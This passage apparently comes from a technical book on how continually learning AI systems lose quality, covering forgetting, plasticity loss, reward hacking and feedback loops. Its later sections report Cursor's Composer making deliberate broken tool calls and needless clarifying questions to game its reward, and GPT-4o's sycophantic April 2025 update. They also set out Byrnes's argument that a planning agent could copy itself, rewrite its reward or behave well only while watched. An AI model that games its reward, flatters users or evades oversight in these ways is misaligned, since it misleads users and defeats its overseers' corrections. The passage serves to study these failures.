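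Suppose that on Monday the assistant answers every request without asking questions, though half the users would return if it asked one. By Tuesday it has learned to ask, and quality rises from 84% to 85.5%. On Wednesday a competitor opens a rival service, the share of users who return after a question drops to a fifth, and quality falls to 79.8%. The policy did not change between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the change in the environment caused the entire 5.7-point loss.

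Comparing Monday directly with Wednesday splits the change differently. Monday's policy never asks, so the return rate doesn't affect it, and it would still solve 84% on Wednesday. The environment part is then zero and the policy part is −4.2 points. Both splits are correct. The first explains what happened on each day, and the second shows that the company would do better on Wednesday with Monday's policy. Because the split depends on the dates compared, an operator who wants to know what caused a decline should measure often. The operator also needs to keep old checkpoints and run them on some current users, because Monday's records alone can't show how Monday's policy would do on Wednesday.

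A changed requirement belongs to neither part. If the company decides on Thursday to count only wrong answers as failures, the assistant's score rises from 79.8% to 95.8%, even though the assistant and its users behave as they did the day before. The two days' scores are comparable only after someone rescores the old conversations with the new measure.

### What an update chosen for reward does to quality

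The policy part has an exact formula, the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use it to work out how far a learned policy can be from the best one. For an old policy π and a new policy π′ in the same environment, the difference in expected return is

E[A(S₀, A₀) + γA(S₁, A₁) + γ²A(S₂, A₂) + …]

The function A gives advantages relative to the old policy, but the states S and actions A with subscripts come from running the new one. (Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ, so their version looks slightly different.)

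The proof starts from the definition of an action's advantage, which is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When the advantages are summed along a run of the new policy, every value after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

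For the support assistant, only one term of the sum is nonzero. The old policy answers every request, so a hard request has a value of −0.2, and the advantage of asking is 0.81p + 0.2. The new policy behaves differently only on hard requests, which begin a fifth of conversations. The average return therefore rises by 0.2 × (0.81p + 0.2), which is 0.12 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.2, as in the table.

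*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states the lemma for all reward functions, not only the one used in training, so q can replace r. Each action then has a second advantage, measured in quality. (Discounting is unnecessary because the conversations end and the company doesn't mind whether it solves a request on the first turn or the second.) On hard requests, asking has a quality advantage of 0.95p − 0.40, and the switch changes overall quality by a fifth of that, or +1.5 points at p = 0.5 and −4.2 points at p = 0.2.

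An update that favours asking because of its advantage in r thus changes quality by asking's advantage in q, which the learning rule never computes and which need not be positive. Below the break-even return rate, every step towards asking raises the expected reward and lowers quality. Better rewards narrow the range of return rates in which reward and quality disagree, but small mismatches can easily remain. If the company gave a reward of 1 for a solved request and 0 otherwise, but kept the discount factor of 0.9, the learner would prefer asking only at return rates above 47%. Between 42% and 47%, it would still choose the action that is worse by the company's own measure.

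The lemma also shows why operators can misjudge an update before releasing it. The change in quality depends on the advantages in situations the new policy will meet, but the available data usually come from the old policy. Kakade and Langford show that the average advantage over the old policy's states predicts the direction of change for a sufficiently small step, but that a full switch to the new policy can cause significant degradation. The 2023 monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* adds a companion result for the part of the change due to the environment, which expresses the difference between one policy's values in two decision processes as a sum of errors at successive steps.

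### Decline without learning

Quality can also fall when the reward reflects it perfectly. The simplest case is a frozen policy in a changing environment, where the policy part of the change is zero by definition. Behdin and colleagues isolate this case in the Rusting Pendulum, their simulation with the rusting joint. The agent applies torque to a hinged rod to raise it and hold it upright, and its penalty shrinks towards zero as the rod becomes steadier. Friction in the joint grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise. A Sarsa learner with a constant step size runs for 250,000 steps without a reset. Behdin and colleagues save a checkpoint of its policy every 30,000 steps and run each one without further updates.

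The later checkpoints do as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but deteriorate on the rusting one, because a policy that learned at low friction has never trained with the larger torques that a stiff joint requires. Behdin and colleagues saw the same trend across 30 runs. They present it as performance curves, without giving a number for the average loss, and note that tuning the learning rate may reduce the gap. The gap between the learner and an old checkpoint in the current environment is the part of the change in quality that comes from the policy, and here the learner does better.

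Continued learning does not repair every such loss. In the support assistant example, when the return rate falls from a half to a fifth, the best policy by q is to go back to answering. But asking has the higher expected reward at every return rate, so the learner keeps asking and the company keeps losing the 5.7 points. The pendulum learner recovers because its reward is also the experimenters' measure of success.

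### Noisy updates

A learner with the right reward in a constant environment can still make itself worse, because it estimates advantages from a limited number of outcomes. Suppose the company's help pages are now good enough for answers to solve 90% of hard requests, and half the users return after being asked a question. Answering everything solves 94% of all requests, compared with 85.5% when the learner asks about the hard ones, and it also earns more reward.

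The Q-learner from the earlier example has already learned that an easy request is worth 0.9, and it starts with both estimates for hard requests at 0. It never explores and begins by answering. If its first answer fails, or the first succeeds and the second fails, the estimate for answering drops below 0, and the learner switches to asking, whose estimate is still 0. Each time it asks, it moves the estimate for asking towards 0 if the user leaves, and towards 0.9 times the estimated value of an easy request if the user returns. An occasional wrong answer to an easy request lowers that value but doesn't make it negative. In practice the estimate for asking therefore stays at or above 0, and the learner never answers a hard request again. The two sequences have a combined probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so about one learner in five would settle on a policy 8.5 points worse than the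 one it started with because of a single failed answer.

Exploration would let it recover, and averaging over many conversations before changing the policy would make the mistake rare. But general guarantees are weak. Kakade and Langford give a standard bound for a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates of the old policy's state values are off by at most δ, the new policy's value can be lower than the old one's by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 18δ, so an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 1.8, when returns in the support example only range from −1 to 1. Most errors do far less damage than this worst case, but a value function that looks accurate still doesn't guarantee that the next policy will be better.

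### Forgetting

In a table of values, an error about hard requests affects only hard requests. A neural network uses the same weights for everything, so an update in one situation changes behaviour in others. If an update moves the weights by Δθ, the log-probability of some other action a′ in some other state s′ changes by approximately

∇ ln π(a′|s′, θ) · Δθ

This product is zero when the two situations share no parameters, but it is rarely zero in a neural network. When such side effects add up to a substantial loss of performance, the result is called catastrophic forgetting.

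The reward often doesn't reveal the damage. Suppose users ask the assistant about year-end invoices only in January. From February to December, no reward depends on its answers to these questions, so updates for other requests can gradually make those answers worse. The performance difference lemma implies the same, because it averages only over the states that the policy visits. Requests that users make every day are safer, because worse answers to them lower the reward.

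Under a fixed q, forgetting a task lowers quality only if the requirements still include that task. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that someone who learned tennis as a child may play badly later without practice, and they consider it unclear whether a continual learner must perform well on every earlier task. The requirements usually do still include safety behaviour, and forgetting it can reduce quality a lot. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on 3,000 randomly chosen, harmless examples of instructions and responses. The success rate of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

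That was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they used the same prompts for both methods and trained dozens of models with different settings. The reinforcement learning was on-policy, with a reward that recorded only success or failure. They tested the language models on general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming, among other abilities, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

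Models trained by reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities nearly unchanged as they improved on the new task. The supervised models also improved, but with substantial forgetting. This was most severe when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a steep drop in other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far each method moves the policy, measured by KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to the same response. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 50%, and three different correct answers with probabilities 30%, 10% and 10%. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The new policy is always correct, and its KL divergence from the old one is ln 2, about 0.69. If a supervised dataset instead contains only one of the 10% answers, a model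 that learns to give it every time is also always correct, but its divergence is ln 10, about 2.30. On-policy learning resembles the rescaling, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a success-or-failure reward and some regularity conditions, policy-gradient learning converges to the policy closest to the starting one that always succeeds.

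To test the explanation, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They then measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing, which it had also learned. Divergence from the original policy on the digit task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. When they gave the supervised learner the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, it forgot even less than the reinforcement learner. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the old policy, which on-policy learning happens to encourage. A comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task supports this. The two on-policy methods forgot less than the two that used fixed data, whether or not they also learned from wrong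 answers.

The theorem and the experiments don't quite match. KL divergence depends on direction, and the theorem minimises it in one direction, while divergence in the other direction best predicted forgetting. This probably matters little, because the theorem's direction predicted forgetting nearly as well on the digit task, explaining 93% of the variation.

In a later study, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They measured 15 behaviours that operators care about more directly, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and agreement with mistaken users. The average shift, in either direction, was 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning. Of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 18 met the researchers'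 5-point criterion for a shift after supervised fine-tuning, and 3 did after reinforcement learning. All three were in the largest model, which resisted attacks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but became much more likely to invent facts. Elcock and colleagues say their reinforcement learning used a KL penalty to anchor each model to its starting version. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one, so some of the stability may come from the penalty. Adding a strong penalty of this kind to supervised training roughly halved the drift, from 4.68 to 2.29 points in the two models tested, but removed some of the improvements.

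Both studies weaken the claim that a deployed policy will quickly forget skills it isn't being trained on, at least when it learns on-policy. But they follow models through training on one task at a time. A product that updates every two hours goes through more than 4,000 updates in a year, and small changes to its policy can add up to a large one. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether their result holds for the largest models and for reinforcement learning from off-policy data.

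### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new material. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is different from forgetting old material. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using a long series of equally difficult image-recognition tasks. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on new pictures of them. On early tasks, it classified up to 88% of the pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, networks with standard training did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

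In another experiment, a network learned to classify images, with five new classes added at a time until it had learned 100. At first the earlier learning helped, and the network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it became less accurate than the one trained from scratch, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Retraining from scratch can therefore give a better network than continuing to train the old one.

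The results for reinforcement learning are more dramatic. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that developers have also applied to language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse, averaged over 100 runs. When they repeated the task with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. This second decline came entirely from changes in the policy, since neither an outside change nor an error in the reward explains it. The robot would have kept walking with a checkpoint frozen at peak performance.

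In the networks, most units became dormant, the remaining ones became less diverse, and the weights kept growing. Dohare and colleagues interpret this as the same loss of plasticity they found in image recognition. They caution that reinforcement learning experiments can't be as conclusive, because the agent's behaviour also determines the data it learns from. Several common techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the problem worse in their image experiments. Behdin and colleagues cite separate work from 2024 that found Adam unsuitable for adapting step sizes in a simple continual learning problem.

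Dohare and colleagues also found that penalizing large weights helped in many cases. Their own method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to fresh random values at each step. This eliminated plasticity loss in the 100-class experiment and, combined with a slight weight penalty, largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt to new friction. Plasticity loss is thus a defect of standard training methods that engineers can reduce if they know about it. The researchers did not study large language models systematically because it would have been too expensive, so it remains uncertain how soon such a model would lose plasticity under continual updates.

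The walking robot also limits what the Rusting Pendulum can show about the benefits of continual learning. The pendulum learner used a linear function of fixed features, which has no hidden units to go dormant, and it ran for 250,000 steps. The walking robot, trained with PPO, was still improving after that many steps.

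## When reward rises and quality falls

When the simulated robot's walking collapsed, its reward fell along with its quality, so anyone watching the reward would have seen the problem. In reward hacking, the reward rises while quality falls, so the record of rewards makes the policy look successful.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea precise. They call the reward that a system learns from the proxy, and the reward that expresses what its designers want the true reward. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are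 hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A learner that moves from π to π′ gains proxy reward and loses true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but half the true reward. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair is unhackable because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has an expected reward of 0.5 by both measures, while cleaning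 only the kitchen every day has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Among all policies that choose actions with probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. An expected return weights each reward by how often the policy earns it. Unless one of those conditions holds, some small shift in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because small shifts are possible there too. Harmless imperfect proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but a policy-gradient learner changes its probabilities by small amounts rather than choosing from such a list.

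The definition is strict because it counts a reversal of any size, even one that no learner would come across. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but it won't discover how to do that by washing dishes. The support assistant's reward and its solution rate also form a hackable pair when few users return after a question, though asking a question is hardly an exploit. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable pair is far from certain to be hacked.

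An operator can distinguish hacking from other causes of decline by asking how undoing the change in behaviour would affect the expected reward. If the cause was an error, such as giving up on a good action after one unlucky failure, undoing the change would raise both reward and quality. If the cause was forgetting, undoing it would restore quality in situations that currently bring no reward, so the reward would barely change. If the cause was a hack, undoing it would lower the reward. More experience with the same reward therefore tends to correct an error but entrench a hack.

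*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes rewards that score the wrong thing from environments with bugs or missing constraints that let an agent bypass the task. Engineers have to rewrite the reward in the first case and fix the environment in the second, although the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and constraints define a task together.

### Why further learning raises the risk

The argument that a system will hack its reward more if it keeps learning depends on four premises, each of which can fail: the reward omits something that matters, the learner keeps searching for more reward, it can find a way to exploit the omission, and the exploit spreads faster than people correct it.

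It is safest to assume that the reward omits something in the requirements. For a product with many kinds of users, nobody can write a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the requirements do. An omission makes reward hacking possible, but not certain. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues cited experiments from the same year by Pan and others, who had deliberately made their proxy rewards imperfect. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

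A frozen policy doesn't search. A learner also stops searching if every attempt already earns the maximum reward, because no action then has a positive advantage. This can happen with exercises that a program marks as right or wrong, but it is unlikely when the reward comes from users' reactions, which vary and rarely reach a maximum. A long period of stable behaviour doesn't show that the search is over. In 2021, researchers working with a widely studied simulation of a running animal reported a new cartwheeling movement that exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

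On-policy learning can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes takes, so a policy may never learn an exploit that requires a long, improbable sequence of steps. But in a large product, improbable actions occur often. Cursor Tab receives 400 million requests a day, so a response with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about 400 times a day.

The last premise, about speed, is harder to judge because hacks can spread suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. The policy-gradient update alone can produce this pattern. With two actions, the average change in an action's probability x is proportional to x²(1 − x)² times its advantage over the alternative. Suppose a hack starts at 0.1% of responses, its advantage stays constant, and it takes a year to reach half of all responses.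 It would stay below 1% for about 89% of that year, then rise from 10% to 50% in about the last five days. Practical training methods rescale their steps, so real timings will differ, but a low rate of hacking over many months is weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

### How far a policy can follow an imperfect reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised further against a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then trained a language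 model to score well on a proxy and checked its responses with the large model, whose score they call the gold reward.

They describe how far the policy has moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and R(0) = 0. (Here α is a fitted constant and not the step size.) The gold reward first rises and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation. They found a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − βd), when they left the policy alone, generated n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. They proposed this formula from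 tests with n up to 1,000 and then checked its predictions with n up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, and a policy can then increase length far past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training proxies on more comparisons also reduced the decline. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance and had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn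 that this finding may depend on their settings.

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported that the same formula fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

A deployed learner has an advantage over the models in these experiments, because it can collect fresh feedback on its latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might be worth. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model before each, and α and β stay the same. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

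R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

If each round covers the same short distance, the gold reward keeps growing in proportion to d. This would be very good for continual learning, but Gao and colleagues say it follows from simplifying assumptions that still needed testing.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the simulated labeller 7 billion. Fresh feedback helped a lot. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each new reward model on all the feedback so far worked best. However, gains levelled off after about three rounds instead of staying constant as in the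 formula, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant.

The policy used to start each round also mattered. Discarding the latest policy and restarting from the original one was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, using a fixed-size sample of old and new feedback, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. This is a problem for continual learning, which normally continues from the latest policy. Correcting the reward may not be enough once a policy has exploited it, and restarting from an early checkpoint loses some of what the system has learned since. The models were small and the labeller was simulated, so it is unclear how severe the problem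 is in large products.

The amount of feedback sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove, in a simplified model, that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between responses, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling on the gain and risks overoptimisation. If p is 0.01, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the useful divergence from about 5.3 to 9.9 but raises the ceiling by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that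 a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

If feedback arrived at a steady rate, the divergence it could support would therefore grow only logarithmically with time. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so an unrestrained learner would soon diverge further than its feedback supports. The theorem doesn't quite cover a deployed learner, because it assumes that someone picks the pairs for comparison without information about their rewards, whereas a learner's past rewards influence which responses users see next. Fresh feedback on the right responses may support more divergence than the formula allows, as the first rounds in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggest.

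### Composer's broken calls and needless questions

Cursor's programming model, Composer, learned two hacks while training on interactions with real users. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

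Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but a policy-gradient update can produce them without any intention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the baseline is 0. Composer emits a broken call with probability x, and a genuine attempt succeeds with probability s. The discarded calls contribute nothing to the update, so the average step towards broken calls comes entirely from the genuine attempts:

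α x(1 − x)(1 − 2s)

Broken calls become more common on tasks that Composer solves 20% of the time, where the last factor is 0.6, and rarer on tasks it solves 90% of the time, where the factor is −0.8. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it the average return, which is an improvement only where failure is likely.

Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, but they don't say how they noticed it. In the invented version, a reward of −1 for a broken call changes the last factor to −2s, which is negative whenever Composer has any chance of succeeding. The mistake was in a rule about which data to keep, not in the reward formula or the programming environment. They warn that a model can learn to exploit any such step between users' behaviour and the training update.

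In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depends on its code edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking as edits became rarer, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise that share. They haven't published the new function.

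Cursor Tab also receives a reward of 0 when it shows no suggestion, but its engineers intended that. Someone who asks Composer to change a program is waiting for the change, so making no edit to avoid a bad one leaves the request unmet, and the reward didn't account for that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

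OpenAI had trained the update with several reward signals, including a new one from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The new signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings may therefore have been only part of the cause.

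The tests before release gave mixed results:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
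- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit item in their testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Two days of monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating behaviour or personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

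The episode shows that approval from real users can reward behaviour that lowers quality. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the model had become worse at meeting requirements that hadn't changed. The change came from a discrete update based partly on user feedback, not from continual learning, so the episode can't show how quickly a policy that updates itself would become sycophantic.

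The A/B test was not an independent check either, because it measured approval partly through the same kind of ratings that had served as a reward. If users like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it, so the company can learn little from their agreement. If each update to a continual learner had to pass such a test before release, the learner could pass every time while its quality kept falling.

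### Whether live users expose each hack

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live users increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and notice when it fails, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but whether the reward captures what users want is disputed.

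The argument works best when the user can see the harm and has a reason to object. A developer who asks for a change and gets a failed tool call knows that something is wrong. Even so, Composer's needless questions became more common while real users were responding to them. The users' reactions didn't reverse the trend through the reward, and engineers spotted it only because they were tracking the share of responses with edits. Live use supplied the evidence for a bug report, but someone still had to choose the metric and write the report.

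GPT-4o is a harder case because users' approval was part of the cause. Live use did expose the problem, as Jackson and colleagues could fairly point out. OpenAI's monitoring after the full release included feedback from a much larger group of users than the small test, and the company withdrew the update within days. But users in the test had seemed to like the update, so a learning rule that had only their ratings would have had no reason to withdraw it.

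Users are also bad at detecting harm that comes later or falls on someone else. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A developer may accept an edit with a security flaw that an attacker finds a year later, and by then the reward will have made similar edits more likely. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. This should help with faults that users can see. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would catch advice that users come to regret, but not advice that harms other people or leaves users misinformed but satisfied.

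### Letting users correct the reward

One response to imperfect rewards is to let the reward change as well. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes this for agents that learn over months or years. Rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results or a user's resting heart rate, rather than from experts who judge the actions in advance. A neural network would combine these signals into a single reward suited to each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. Users' reports of how satisfied they were would then be used to adjust the network.

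The agent would thus learn at two levels. At the lower level, it would change its policy to increase the current reward. At the upper level, the system would change the reward so that the resulting behaviour earns better feedback from users. Silver and Sutton argue that this would let people correct a bad reward step by step. For example, if an agent had the goal of making paperclips, people would show concern and its reward would change long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people revise the goals they set each other when they see someone gaming the system, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

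Composer's history supports part of this. Its engineers corrected the reward by trial and error, and the product stayed in use, but they made the corrections by reasoning about what the reward had left out. Silver and Sutton's upper level would rely on users' feedback, which is an imperfect proxy for users' interests. Unless the two rank policies identically, some changes will improve feedback and leave users worse off, and a system that optimises feedback will tend to find those changes. For GPT-4o, that feedback could have been the same ratings that had favoured agreeable answers. Silver and Sutton's preference for measured consequences would help where consequences can be measured, but it is hard to say which measurement would have shown that a chatbot was encouraging someone's unfounded doubts.

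Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, objects more broadly in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but thinks their plan for controlling them will fail. Part of his argument is that agents can exploit flawed rewards. If an agent's reward depends on the number of steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. In a related post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects such failures to become a major problem again with future agents because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language.

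He also describes a failure that can occur even with a correct reward. An agent that plans ahead chooses between plans using its value function, which it has learned from past rewards. The value function's estimates may be badly wrong for a plan unlike anything the agent has done before. The actual reward corrects them only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward.

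Byrnes accepts that developers can usually deal with hacks through what he calls the usual agent debugging loop, in which they train the agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He calls this a great approach for now. But he worries that an agent good enough at planning will treat its programmers' interventions as another obstacle to plan around. It could then behave well while people are watching, leaving them nothing to correct. More feedback wouldn't help, because the agent's behaviour would no longer be reliable evidence of what it would do if it had the chance.

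Byrnes says that his argument concerns agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and that today's language models get most of theirs from imitating human text. In the comments under his post, he expected the debugging loop to keep working for the reasoning models of early 2025, including for their tendency to lie and cheat on tasks. He bases his conclusion about future agents on reasoning about how they would plan, not on experiments. But Silver and Sutton's proposal is also about future agents, and they offer no experiment to show that user feedback would keep such agents in check. They acknowledge that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene if agents pursued long-term goals on their own.

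Byrnes's comments favour continual learning in one respect. An agent that keeps learning updates on each unfamiliar situation it meets, so the situation soon becomes familiar, whereas a frozen policy could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The exceptions he names are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids exploring. Composer's needless questions were a mild, unplanned form of this avoidance. When Composer asked a question instead of making a risky edit, it missed the user's reaction to the edit, which might have shown that the edit was worth making.

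## When the policy changes what it learns from

Composer's questions changed which reactions it could learn from. A policy in use can also change the people who react. If a news service keeps recommending one topic, its users may come to like that topic more, and the next update learns from their changed tastes. Lyft's matching system moves drivers around the city with every match, which changes the supply of drivers it learns from next.

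### Rising reward from an unchanged policy

Suppose that 55% of a news service's users prefer topic A and 45% prefer topic B. In each period the service shows everyone the topic that the majority prefers, and its reward is the share of users who get the topic they prefer. Preferences move a tenth of the way towards whatever the service shows, so the share of users who prefer B shrinks by a tenth each time. After t periods, the share who prefer A is

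1 − 0.45 × 0.9ᵗ.

After ten periods this is 84%, and the reward has risen from 0.55 to 0.84. But the service shows exactly what it showed on the first day, and it still satisfies 55% of users by their initial preferences.

The example complicates the earlier split of a quality change into a policy part and an environment part. If the company measures quality by what users prefer now, the whole gain of 29 points belongs to the environment part because the policy stayed the same, even though the policy caused the environment to change. To find out how much of a shift in users' tastes the recommendations caused, the company would have to withhold them from some comparable users and track how those users' tastes change.

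The high reward is also weak evidence of what users wanted. If the service had shown B from the start, against most users' wishes, 81% of users would have preferred B after ten periods.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback loop a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ the loss, a penalty for prediction errors. The performative risk is

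PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

A model's parameters determine both its predictions and the data that its use produces. Its performative risk is its expected loss on those data, and a performatively optimal model is one that minimizes this risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data produced by its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

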